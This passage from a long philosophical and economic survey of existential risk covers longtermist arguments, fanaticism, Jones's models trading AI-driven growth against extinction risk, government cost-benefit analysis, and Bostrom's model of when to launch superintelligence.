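Greaves and MacAskill compared modern longtermists to imaginary medieval ones, who might have tried to help the future by spreading Christianity, perhaps violently, and would never have thought of bringing forward the scientific revolution. They answered that people can only act on the possibilities they know about, and that a society unsure how to help can fund research or save its money until it knows more. For example, Benjamin Franklin left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia, and two centuries later the funds held nearly $5 million and $2.3 million. Greaves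 and MacAskill's answer defends the medieval longtermists' rationality well, but it gives little reason to trust the 1% figure for AI.

Greaves and MacAskill's argument needs a pure time preference of almost zero, but it does not strictly need the total view. Someone with a person-affecting view may see little loss in extinction beyond the deaths it causes, but Greaves and MacAskill also considered a dictator who hands power to a machine programmed with his goals. That regime might last as long as civilisation, and a large population would live either under it or under something better. Preventing it could be worthwhile even for someone who thinks the future is bad on balance. Someone with a strict person-affecting view can still reject this reasoning because of the non-identity problem, which is also why Greaves and MacAskill rejected such views.

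Option B could be better without anyone being obliged to choose it. Greaves and MacAskill argued that a person ought to choose something close to the best option when the stakes are very high and the best option requires little sacrifice and violates no serious moral constraint. In wartime, for example, people lose the right to many ordinary comforts. A critic might object that Option B gives each future person only a minute chance of benefit. They replied that the same was true of a Briton's decision to fight in the Second World War, and is true of a decision to vote. But they conceded in a footnote that the voter and the soldier are not passing up a chance to save many identified people. This difference matters if we can name the 1,000 people in Option A.

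### Thorstad's objection

Many people who want to spend heavily on preventing extinction also think the risk is high. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad extended a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski to argue that high risk usually weakens the case for this spending. He published a later version as *High risk, low reward* (2023).

Suppose that every century humanity survives has value v, and that each century brings the same probability r of extinction. Humanity survives the first century with probability 1 − r, the first two with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is

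v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) ÷ r.

If r is 20%, this is 4v. Now suppose that someone removes all the risk from this century but none from later ones. The first century is then certain, and each later term loses one factor of (1 − r), so the total becomes

v + v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + … = v ÷ r,

which is 5v. The gain is v ÷ r − v(1 − r) ÷ r = v, whatever r is. If r is 1%, the future goes from 99v to 100v and the gain is still v. Making one century perfectly safe is worth exactly one century.

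Pessimism about extinction risk further weakens the case for giving if a donation cuts the risk by a fixed number of percentage points. Cutting this century's risk by one point adds v when the risk is 1% a century, but only v/20 when it is 20%, because humanity would probably die out soon afterwards anyway.

Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate now looks much less cautious, because it gives humanity an expected million years, which requires an extinction risk of only about 0.01% a century. If the risk stays at 20%, and 10 billion people live in each century, then surviving this century is worth 50 billion lives instead of 10^14. Spending on pandemics would then do less than a thousandth as much good as spending on bednets. Their AI programme would save 0.05 lives per $100, which is still twice as many as bednets, but on their main estimate it was 40 trillion times as good as bednets.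 Thorstad's argument therefore removes the astronomical advantage of preventing extinction, but it doesn't always make bednets the better choice.

### Whether the time of perils is real

According to the time of perils hypothesis, existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the present period. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in every later one, and each century humanity survives has value v. If humanity survives this century, the expected value of this century and all later ones is v ÷ 0.0001, or 10,000v. With an 80% chance of survival, the expected value is 8,000v. Removing this century's risk raises it to 10,000v, a gain of 2,000v, compared with a gain of v if the risk were 20% in every century.

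The gain is large only if the risk falls steeply and soon. If the risk fell only to 1% a century, the gain would be 20v. If it fell to 0.01% a century after ten dangerous centuries, the gain would be about 270v. After twenty dangerous centuries it would be about 30v, and after fifty it would be hardly more than v.

One reason to expect the risk to fall is that the high estimates concern only the near future. Thorstad took his 20% from Ord, who put the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at 1 in 6, and from a survey of 19 people at a 2008 conference, whose median estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100 was 19%. Neither figure implies that the 25th century will be as dangerous as this one. People may also develop better defences, and once they live around several stars, no asteroid or volcano could kill them all.

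However, settling other planets might do little to stop engineered diseases, nuclear war or hostile machines, which Ord thinks are more dangerous than natural disasters. This objection is more convincing for machines, which could follow people to other stars, than for a virus. A century ago, hardly anyone could have imagined the dangers that now seem greatest, and new technology may keep producing more. For the total risk to fall to 0.01% a century, a tenth of Ord's upper limit for natural risk alone, human-made dangers would have to disappear almost completely.

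A fall that large is far from certain, but Thorstad's conclusion holds only if it is very improbable. If there is a 1% chance that the time of perils hypothesis is true in the form above, and otherwise the risk stays at 20%, removing this century's risk is worth about 21v. The value drops back to around v only if the chance is well below 1 in 1,000. It is hard to see what evidence could justify so much confidence about the next ten thousand centuries.

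### Tarsney's model of effects that fade

The good done by a grant that prevents human extinction could be cancelled if humanity died out later anyway. The grant might also make no difference after a few million years if, without humans, another intelligent species would have evolved on Earth or arrived from elsewhere. *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, models both possibilities.

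He compared two ways of giving away $1 million. One was a public health programme that saves about 333 lives, which he valued at 10,000 quality-adjusted life years (years of life weighted by how good they are). The other was work to prevent an existential catastrophe in the next thousand years. The expected value of the second grant is

p × ∫ (E + S × n(t)) × e^(−rt) dt,

where t is time in years, starting a thousand years from now. The other terms are:

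- p is the increase in the probability that civilisation survives the next thousand years.
- E is the value of civilisation on Earth per year, and S is the value per settled star per year.
- n(t) is the number of stars that people have settled by time t.
- r is now the expected number of cancelling events per year, of either kind, so e^(−rt) is the probability that none has happened by time t.

Tarsney chose mostly cautious values. He supposed that humanity could raise its chance of survival by one percentage point if everyone worked on nothing else for a thousand years. A million dollars buys about 20,000 of the 10^16 hours of work available in that time, so p, the increase in the chance of survival, is 2 × 10^-14. He set E at 6 billion quality-adjusted life years per year, roughly the value of today's world. He assumed that an average star would support 300 million people and that settlers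 would spread at a tenth of the speed of light until the last stars burn out. He also considered a version in which nobody leaves the Earth and civilisation ends within 500 million years.

The table gives the value of the second grant as a multiple of the public health grant.

| Cancelling events per year | Chance of at least one per century | People settle the stars | People stay on Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
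| 10^-3 | 10% | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |
| 10^-4 | 1% | 3.3 | 0.0001 |
| 10^-5 | 0.1% | 33,000 | 0.001 |
| 10^-6 | 0.01% | 47 million | 0.01 |
| 10^-8 | 0.0001% | 450 billion | 1.2 |

If people settle the stars, preventing catastrophe is better when r, the rate of cancelling events, is below about 0.000135 a year, or 1.3% a century. If they stay on Earth, r must be below about 0.000000012 a year, or roughly 1 in 800,000 per century. Tarsney thought the first threshold plausible and the second extremely demanding. Space settlement matters so much because the number of settled stars grows with the cube of time. If cancelling events are ten times rarer, the grant's effect lasts ten times as long and can be worth 10,000 times as much.

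These thresholds also depend heavily on p. Greaves and MacAskill's AI estimate implies that $1 million buys a one-in-100-million reduction in risk, which is 500,000 times Tarsney's p. With that figure, preventing catastrophe would be the better option even if nobody left the Earth, as long as r was below 0.6% a year, or about 45% a century. So for spending on AI, whether their estimate is right matters more than whether people will reach other stars.

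Tarsney concluded that at an r of 10^-5, nearly all the value of the grant comes within about a million years, so someone could be a longtermist without caring what happens in a billion years. He also expected the effects of changing institutions or values to fade sooner than those of preventing extinction, partly because later generations might make the same changes anyway. This adds to the doubt about whether MacAskill's work on flourishing can be as valuable as work on survival.

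### Tiny probabilities of enormous value

Nobody knows r, so Tarsney averaged over the possibilities. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that people will settle the stars and, if they do, a 1 in 1,000 chance that r is 10^-6 or less. Preventing catastrophe is then at least 47 times as good as the public health grant. If there is also a one-in-a-million chance that each star could support the 10^25 minds Bostrom imagined, it is more than 100 billion times as good. (One of the paper's reviewers suggested that the chance of such minds might be as low as 10^-1000, which Tarsney reasonably thought overconfident.)

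The 47 comes almost entirely from a future with a one-in-a-million probability, in which the grant has a 2 × 10^-14 chance of making the difference. The donor therefore gives up saving 333 lives for a 1 in 50 quintillion chance of a vast benefit. Tarsney accepted that the case for longtermism may depend on a willingness to make such trades, which philosophers call fanaticism. He added that someone more optimistic about p and space settlement could rely on much larger probabilities.

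Greaves and MacAskill gave a simpler example. One option saves 1,000 people for certain, and the other has a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving 10^18. The second saves a million people in expectation, but anyone who chooses it will almost certainly let 1,000 people die without saving anyone. They considered this one of the most plausible ways their argument might fail.

The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas devised a paradox, summarised by Greaves and MacAskill, to show that fanaticism is difficult to avoid. It begins with a choice between saving 1,000 lives for certain and taking a gamble with a 99% chance of saving vastly more. Nearly everyone would take the gamble. Each further step multiplies the chance by 0.99 and again enormously increases the number of lives that could be saved. Each new gamble seems better than the last, but after about 2,750 steps the chance of saving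 anyone is one in a trillion. If each gamble is better than the one before, and betterness carries over from step to step, the last gamble is better than saving 1,000 people for certain.

Someone who rejects this conclusion can say that each gamble is better than the one before it, but that the last is not better than the first. But then she has no consistent ranking, and a series of apparent improvements could take her from a good option to a terrible one. Otherwise, she must at some step reject the next gamble, however large its prize. Beckstead and Thomas call this timidity and showed that it leads to extreme caution in some cases. It can also make a choice depend on things the choice can't affect, so that a donor might need to know how many happy people live in a distant galaxy before deciding whom to help on Earth.

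Ignoring every probability below some threshold has a more practical problem. If $1 billion lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe by 1 in 100,000, a donor who gives $10,000 lowers it by 1 in 10 billion. If 100,000 such donors each decide that their own chance is too small to count, together they give up a 1 in 100,000 chance of saving everyone. That is ten times the one-in-a-million risk that people reduce by wearing a helmet on a 35-mile bicycle ride. This counts against Greaves and MacAskill's view that their argument is safer for societies than for individuals, because a society's budget is only the sum of many smaller gifts.

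Acting on tiny probabilities also causes problems. A donor who does so must give up guaranteed benefits whenever someone describes a large enough prize that she can't rule out. Tarsney notes that if she also averages over moral theories, even a slight belief in the total view might outweigh all her other moral views.

Even more basically, the donor may not know whether she is helping. Tarsney's p is a difference between two probabilities, so it can be negative. Research on new diseases might prevent a pandemic or cause one through an accident. When p is 2 × 10^-14, an overlooked 1 in 10^13 chance that the grant causes extinction would make it harmful. Greaves and MacAskill answer that work on safety is surely more likely to succeed than to backfire. This is believable when the expected gain is 1 in 100,000, but nobody can estimate the effects of a grant to one part in ten trillion.

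In earlier work, Tarsney proposed a compromise in which people must choose an option that stochastically dominates the others, but may otherwise ignore small probabilities rather than always maximise expected value. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of total value, and a higher chance of reaching some level. The total value of the world is already very uncertain for reasons nobody can control, so a small chance of an enormous benefit can improve the odds of reaching every level by more than a guaranteed but modest benefit does. Tarsney thinks there is probably enough uncertainty that people must prevent existential risk when this has the higher expected value, but he calls the case borderline.

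Even a donor who accepts all of this knows only where the next dollar should go. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, their chapter in the 2025 collection, Greaves and Tarsney distinguish the minimal longtermism that the standard arguments support from a much more far-reaching kind, and reach no firm conclusion about which is more plausible. Greaves and MacAskill had already said they were not sure their view would hold if the world spent 10% of its income on the best work for the far future. Their figures can justify spending a first billion dollars but don't show when to stop. A government might justify a large budget by counting only the lives of its present citizens.

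## Economic growth against extinction risk: Jones's model and public spending

Even a government that counts only its present citizens must decide how much of their income to give up for their safety. Economists start from what people already pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million to save one life in expectation, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. American agencies estimate this value mainly from the extra wages workers get for dangerous jobs. It applies only to small risks, since hardly anyone would accept certain death for $10 million.

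The same kind of figure can show how much danger faster growth is worth. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones imagines an artificial intelligence that raises consumption per person by 10% a year, five times the usual American rate, but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in each year of use. Society chooses how many years to run it, and the survivors keep their new standard of living forever. Jones calls his figures for the risk "completely made up", because he mainly wants to know what the answer depends on. (A journal published a version, *The AI Dilemma*, in 2024.)

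### How quickly money loses its value

Jones gives each living person a yearly utility of

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) ÷ (1 − γ),

or ū + log c if γ is 1. Here c is consumption, with today's American average set at 1. The curvature parameter γ does the same job as η in the Ramsey equation. If a person's consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much to her when γ is 1, a quarter as much when γ is 2 and an eighth as much when γ is 3. Being dead has a utility of zero, and the constant ū makes being alive better than that.

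Jones values a year of life at about $250,000, or six times the average consumption of $40,000. Another year of running the AI carries a 1% risk of extinction, so the expected loss of life is worth 1% × 6 = 6% of consumption. The AI also adds 10% to consumption, so society should switch it on. But as people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to what they consume. Society should stop running the AI when a year of life is worth ten times consumption, because the expected loss then equals the 10% gain.

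If γ is 1, society should use the AI until people are 55 times richer, which takes 40 years and carries a 33% risk of extinction. If γ is 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk has reached 4%. If γ is 3, it should stop after about two and a half years, when the total risk has reached 2%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the expected loss is 12% from the start, and society should leave the AI off at all three values of γ.

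The answer changes so much because a γ above 1 puts a ceiling on how well off a person can be. With γ at 1, utility is 6 + log c, which rises without limit. With γ at 2, it is 7 − 1/c. Someone with average consumption already has 6, and infinite wealth would give her only 7, so no amount of money can add more than a sixth to the value of her life. With γ at 3, the ceiling is 6.5. In lecture slides, Jones (2025) observes that nobody needs a fourth flat-screen television, but people do need more years in which to enjoy what they have. (This ceiling, like Ramsey's Bliss, applies to one person's welfare. Total value can still grow with the number of people.)

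In their work on climate policy, Stern set γ to 1 and Nordhaus set it to 2. One argument for the higher value is that if γ is 1 and the AI would immediately bring infinite consumption, society should accept any risk short of certain extinction. Jones reasonably finds this conclusion unappealing.

Rich and poor people should also accept different levels of extinction risk from AI, even though extinction would kill them both. With γ at 2, a person who consumes half the average values a year of life at only 2.5 times her annual consumption, and should want to switch the AI on even at a yearly risk of 2%. Someone who consumes twice the average values it at 13 times her annual consumption, and should refuse even at 1%.

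### When the technology also saves lives

An AI that made people this rich might also cure cancer and heart disease. Jones examines this in a second model, in which society takes a single risk of extinction at the moment it adopts the AI. Without the AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and the mortality hazard, a person's yearly probability of dying, is 1%. The table gives the largest risk society should accept. (Its first row uses a γ of 1.01.)

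| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

With γ at 2 or 3, halving mortality is worth far more than infinite wealth. Longer life avoids the ceiling on the benefits of wealth because it adds good years instead of making each year slightly better. Jones discounts future years by 1% for time and another 1% for mortality, so a constant yearly benefit is worth 50 times its annual amount. Halving mortality cuts the total rate to 1.5% and raises the multiple to about 67. A 75% chance of 67 is worth the same as a certain 50, so society could accept up to a 25% chance of extinction in exchange for longer lives, even without any gain in wealth.

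Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. With γ at 2, both estimates are above the maximum risk accepted in Jones's model if AI brings only growth, but well below it if AI also halves mortality.

Giving more weight to the future has opposite effects in the two cases. If the AI does not lower mortality, the acceptable risk of extinction falls towards zero as the discount rate does. People would eventually become rich without the AI, so they would be risking an endless future to become rich sooner. But if the AI halves mortality and the discount rate is low enough, Jones finds that society should accept a risk of about 91%.

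The second result depends on assuming that lifespans never improve without the AI, an assumption Jones doesn't make about incomes. He also gives a simpler example, in which a fixed number of people are born each year and the AI doubles how long they live. With no discounting, a utilitarian should accept up to a 50% chance of extinction. But if ordinary medicine would double lifespans a century later, and humanity will last another million years, the AI improves only one century out of 10,000, and the acceptable risk falls to about 0.005%. Someone who cares equally about all future people therefore has little reason to risk extinction for a cure that others could find later, though someone who is ill now has more reason to.

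Jones admits that his models leave out the option of waiting until the AI is safer. They also treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. So anyone who agrees with Parfit about extinction should accept less risk than the table allows.

### What safety is worth to people alive now

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones assumes that companies will develop the AI and asks what society should pay to make it safer. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth

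1% × $10 million = $100,000 per person.

This is more than American GDP per person, about $85,000, but paid over two decades it would be about 6% of GDP a year. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He adds that nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount.

The $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk, and safety research might remove only part of it. In a draft from March 2025, Jones's main case assumes that:

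- AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone, ten years from now.
- No amount of spending can remove more than half of this risk.
- Spending one full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.
- The welfare of future generations counts for nothing.

Jones calculates that society should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Changing one assumption at a time gives results from 5.9%, if only a fifth of the risk can be removed, to 29.5%, if people also care about one future generation as large as the present one. In ten million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions, the best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, mostly where the risk was small or hard to reduce.

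These results look much too high. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person, but if a life is valued at $10 million, cutting the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth only about $33,000. The draft appears to measure spending in decades of income and the value of life in years of consumption. If both are measured in years, the best amount to spend is zero in the main case and about 8% of GDP with a 5% risk of extinction, the lower median in the survey of researchers.

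The abstract of the published chapter still concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP is justified in most cases. That may well be true, but only if the risk is higher or the research more effective than in the main case. Jones told Gilson (2026) that he can't say exactly what the right number is.

### Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit case

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley avoid some of this difficulty by estimating the cost of particular measures. They consider catastrophes that would kill at least 5 billion people. Relying on Ord's estimates, they put the risk over the next century at 10% from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from nuclear war. Together, these figures imply that an American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

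Their measures include prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, monitoring of waterways and wastewater for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and research on AI safety. They expect the whole package to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk of a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. If at least five ninths of people would die, the number of American lives saved in expectation is

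0.1% × 5/9 × 330 million ≈ 180,000.

These lives are worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses. Shulman and Thornley discount the benefit at 7% a year for ten years, which leaves $646 billion. About 80% of that, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive. The package is therefore worth buying even if we give no weight to future generations.

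The figure of 0.1 percentage points is a judgment. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that might be ours, and claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. If only present Americans count, the package breaks even at about 0.08 points, which leaves little room for error. But their other assumptions are unfavorable to the package. If a life is valued at $11.8 million and the discount rate is 3%, it breaks even at about 0.03 points, or one world in 3,000.

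Shulman and Thornley have a stronger argument for spending to prevent pandemics, because it doesn't depend on guesses about unprecedented events. By one estimate, Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have come about once a century. Reducing their frequency by a fifth would be worth $32 billion a year, more than Shulman and Thornley's pandemic measures would cost. The United States spent about $3 billion on biosecurity in 2019.

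At their prices, $4 million lowers the risk by 1 in 100 million, the same reduction that Option B offers for extinction risk. Option A, spending the same money on bednets, is still far better for a donor who ignores future generations and counts everyone alive equally. But a government asks whether its own citizens would pay for a measure. Of the 82 lives that Option B saves in expectation, about three would be American, worth around $33 million at $10 million each. That is well above the $4 million cost, so the American government should buy Option B.

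### What the far future should add to a public budget

Caring about the far future would justify spending much more. Shulman and Thornley think this is a problem for anyone who wants a democracy to act on longtermism. If losing future generations would be an overwhelming moral loss, a government should demand extreme sacrifices from its citizens for tiny reductions in risk. It might pay scientists large salaries to stay away from slightly dangerous research, or build underground colonies whose residents never leave. To pay for this, it would have to raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks, and voters would soon remove it.

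Shulman and Thornley therefore want longtermists to ask governments only for what cost-benefit analysis supports. They argue that this would reduce existential risk by almost as much as asking for more would, because the most effective measures already pass that test and further ones add less and less. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen starts to spread and, if it does, a 10% chance that it causes an existential catastrophe. The total risk is 1%. Safer research would halve the first chance and early detection would halve the second. Whichever is adopted first removes 0.5 percentage points, and the other then removes only 0.25.

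On the total view, though, the remaining part could still matter enormously. If Newberry's figure of 10^14 future lives is right, an unpopular policy that removed another 0.01 percentage points of extinction risk would save 10 billion lives in expectation. Shulman and Thornley's best reply is that no democratic government would keep such a policy for long. They add that longtermists have moral reasons to respect what their fellow citizens want, and that people who fear being sacrificed for the future may stop listening to longtermists.

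They do leave some room for longtermism. A refuge that let a few survivors rebuild civilisation would do little for most people alive today, so it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. But citizens might pay for one because they think it right, just as some pay to protect wilderness they will never visit. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges. Longtermists could try to persuade people to pay more. The typical participant in Coleman and colleagues' survey wanted to spend far more than $5, although participants did not have to pay.

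This is a sensible rule for governments, but cost-benefit analysis may not win elections, since voters seldom care whether a policy passes a test that civil servants use. Politicians may need to talk about children and grandchildren to get even the cheapest measures adopted.

### Growing out of danger

Growth might also make people safer. In Jones's model, people value a year of life more as they get richer. With γ at 2, a society twice as rich would give up more than four times as much consumption to avoid the same small risk. In *Existential risk and growth* (2020), Leopold Aschenbrenner used a similar idea to argue that existential risk may rise and then fall as an economy grows, as pollution sometimes does. We might now be in a time of perils, rich enough to build dangerous technology but too poor to spend enough on safety. In that case, faster growth would raise the risk at first but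 improve the chance of long-term survival.

Aschenbrenner and Trammell (2024), in a later paper of the same name, add that faster progress leaves less time at each level of technology. If each level carries a certain risk per year, the total risk is the area under a curve of yearly risk over time, and faster progress reduces that area by compressing the curve along the time axis. Goff (2025) explains that a permanent acceleration could save a civilisation that was otherwise certain to destroy itself. For example, suppose the yearly risk is 10% divided by the level of technology. If the level after t years is t, the risk falls so slowly that a catastrophe is certain eventually. If the level is t², there is about an 84% chance that one never happens.

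The argument fails for the dangers that Ord tied to particular steps, such as inventing a weapon. Moving faster could even make each step more dangerous. If doubling the pace of experiments makes each year four times as risky, the total risk doubles even though the experiments take half as long. Faster progress also doesn't help if every later level of technology is as dangerous as the present one.

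Governments must also respond sensibly to growing wealth. Aschenbrenner and Trammell accept that sufficiently extreme policy failures would undo the benefit, and war is the obvious worry. A commenter in the 2019 forum thread *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* pointed out that countries may build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, however rich they are. According to a summary of his work, Thorstad considers Aschenbrenner's 2020 model the best argument for the time of perils hypothesis, but objects that it attributes the risk to consumption, whereas the worst dangers probably come from new technology. If so, a society could become richer and more careful and still face new dangers faster than it could deal with them.

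In the latest version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) criticise models in which stopping carries no risk. Jones's models are open to this criticism because, in them, leaving the AI off carries no risk of extinction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that if dangerous technology already exists, the growth rate that minimises total risk is usually above zero and may be high. If growth stopped now, for instance, people would have to live with nuclear weapons indefinitely.

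This is a good reason not to stop growth in general, but it doesn't show that people should rush a particular dangerous invention. The working-paper version of the argument concerns a "sector-neutral acceleration", in which all kinds of technology advance faster together. Society could instead develop protective technology first, and *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests that doing so for several years could be quite valuable if transformative AI is near. Adopting the AI in Jones's second model ten years earlier would not reduce its one-time risk, but ten years of safety research might.

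## When people alive today should accept the risk: Bostrom's 2026 timing model

Ten years of safety research might make the AI in Jones's models much less dangerous, but around 600 million people would die in that time, and some of them might have lived for centuries if the AI had come sooner. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works out how long to wait before building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, if only people alive today count. He assumes that it would cure all diseases and reverse ageing unless it killed everyone. He leaves out what he calls arcane considerations, such as aliens, infinite ethics and the moral status of digital minds.

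### The question Bostrom left open in 2003

Bostrom had briefly considered a utilitarian with a person-affecting view at the end of *Astronomical waste*. If nobody alive today will live long enough to benefit from space settlement, each person would lose about 40 years of life to extinction. He called this a large disaster, but "in the same big ballpark" as poverty, hunger and disease. Preventing it would be one important cause among several.

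However, Bostrom thought it overconfident to put the chance that some people now alive will benefit at less than about 1%, because people have forecast technology so poorly. Those who benefit might live for billions of subjective years with much greater mental powers. The value of a 1% chance of this depends on whether such benefits have diminishing returns, as money does. Bill Gates, for example, does not seem enormously happier than people with far less money. Bostrom doubted that extra health and mental capacity lose their value as quickly as money does.

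On the total view, safety always comes first. A person-affecting utilitarian, who cares only about existing people, has a strong reason to want technology to advance quickly, but must weigh those people's risk of dying in a catastrophe against their risk of dying of old age before the technology arrives. Bostrom gave no figures for this tradeoff in 2003.

### Now or never

Bostrom compares developing AI to a dangerous operation for severe heart disease. The patient might die on the operating table, but without the operation she will probably die within months. He thinks this comparison is better than Russian roulette, which critics of AI development sometimes use.

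In his simplest model, people either launch superintelligence at once or never do. If they never do, they have an average of 40 years left, which is roughly the world's life expectancy at birth minus its median age. If the launch succeeds, everyone has the mortality hazard of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country for as long as they live. That is about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

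(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

or when x is below about 97%.

The exact figure of 1,400 years hardly matters. With Austad's estimate of 5,775 years for a person who never ages, the limit on acceptable risk would be about 99%. But if superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the limit would drop to one third. If those 60 years were also twice as good as years are now, the limit would be two thirds.

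A life of 1,400 years may not be worth 35 times as much as one of 40. Bostrom notes that few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining lifespan or die immediately. Drawing on research in health economics, he takes the value of a life to grow with its length raised to the power of about 0.74. Someone with these preferences would want at least a 60% chance of winning the toss, but she would accept a 93% risk of death for the chance to live 1,400 years instead of 40. Even if she valued all years equally but would lose interest in life after 500 of them, as Williams might have predicted, she would accept a risk of about 90%.

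Most people would probably refuse these gambles. They may be making a mistake about an unfamiliar choice, or how people value a few extra decades may be a poor guide to how they value a thousand extra years.

### When waiting pays

In the second model, people can wait while researchers make the AI safer. Let p be the chance that a launch now would kill everyone. Waiting a little longer pays as long as

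r × p > m₀ × (1 − p) − m₁.

The terms are:

- r is the rate at which research reduces the risk. If the risk falls by 10% a year, r is about 0.105.
- m₀ is the mortality hazard before the launch, which is 1/40 or 2.5% a year.
- m₁ is the hazard after a successful launch, which is 1/1,400 or 0.07% a year.

The left side is the yearly gain in the chance of success, and the right side is the yearly loss from waiting. Someone who dies before the launch loses a very long life only if the launch would have succeeded, so the formula multiplies m₀ by 1 − p. It subtracts m₁ because waiting also gives people a year of ordinary life, worth 1/1,400 of the life they hope for.

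Suppose the risk falls by 10% a year. When it is 50%, waiting gains 5.3 percentage points a year and costs about 1.2, so people should wait. When it is 10%, waiting gains 1.1 points and costs 2.2, so they should already have launched. The two sides are equal when

p = (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r) = 18.6%.

If the risk starts at 50%, it reaches this level after 9.4 years. Waiting that long raises life expectancy from 700 years to about 910, although some 1.7 billion of the people now alive die before the launch. Waiting 37 years, until the risk falls to 1%, would reduce life expectancy at the start to about 570 years, so by this measure it would be better to launch immediately with a 50% chance of extinction.

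The table shows how long people should wait according to Bostrom's formula.

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk at which to launch | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | no wait | no wait | no wait | no wait | 17 years |
| 1% | 69% | no wait | no wait | no wait | 14 years | 31 years |
| 10% | 19% | no wait | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years | 15 years |
| 50% | 3% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
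| 90% | 1% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2 years |

The longest waits are for AI that is very dangerous and becomes safer slowly. If research works fast, the risk is soon low enough. If it hardly works at all, people die while they wait and get little in return, so the model favours launching early even at a terrible risk. (If the risk is above 97% and never falls, they should never launch.)

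The model probably overestimates how much people alive today lose by waiting. Bostrom applies a death rate of 2.5% a year from the start, but his figure of 170,000 deaths a day amounts to about 0.76% of the world's population a year. People now alive will die at a higher rate as they get older, so an average of 40 remaining years of life can still be right, but far fewer of them will die in the next decade than the model assumes. With a death rate of 0.76%, the level of risk at which they should launch falls from about 19% to about 6%. That level would then rise as they aged.

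### Discounting, better lives and caution

Bostrom next adds considerations that the first timing model leaves out. The table applies his formulas to an initial risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year. Every row after the first includes a pure time preference of 3% a year.

| Assumptions | Risk at launch | Wait in years |
|---|---|---|
| First timing model | 19% | 9.4 |
| Time preference only | 15% | 11.3 |
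| Life after launch is twice as good | 25% | 6.7 |
| Life after launch is ten times as good | 32% | 4.1 |
| Twice as good, and people are risk-averse | 21% | 8.4 |
| Twice as good, but medicine has already cured ageing | 11% | 14.1 |

Time preference by itself is a reason to wait, because it removes most of the value of living for centuries while barely reducing the weight of the danger of dying soon. But if life after the launch would be much better than life now, an impatient person also wants to reach it sooner. When life after the launch would be twice as good, this second effect is larger, and she should launch sooner than someone with no time preference.

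With these figures, the risk at the best time to launch never goes above 34%, however good the later life would be. Someone with a lot to gain also has a strong reason to make sure she gets it, and waiting improves her chances as long as research lowers the risk faster than people die.

The risk aversion in the table comes from the same health research as the coin toss. It lengthens the wait by less than two years, partly because people who wait also risk dying of old age before the launch.

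A cure for ageing would make a bigger difference if it came without superintelligence. In the last row, people could already expect to live 1,400 years and would accept an 11% risk only because life after the launch would be better. If it would not be better, they should keep waiting as long as research lowered the risk at all. Bostrom adds that an expected cure could also make a longer wait worthwhile. If people were confident that medicine would slow age-related decline by 90% within five years, they could wait 50 years for safer AI with fewer deaths than a ten-year wait would cause today.

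One reader complained that Bostrom calculates the effect of such a breakthrough but never estimates its probability, though he does say it is more plausible if superintelligence is still decades away. This gap is serious because much of the case for accepting a high risk depends on there being no safer way to live longer, and weaker AI might provide one. Jones's models have a similar gap.

### A pause once the system exists

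In the models so far, people could launch superintelligence today. Bostrom also considers how to divide time between developing the system and pausing before its release. He expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study the real system, and to slow down as they solve the easier problems. In his scenarios, researchers reduce the risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first weeks or months, then 25% a year for about another year. After that, the rate falls to 5% or 10%, and eventually to 2%.

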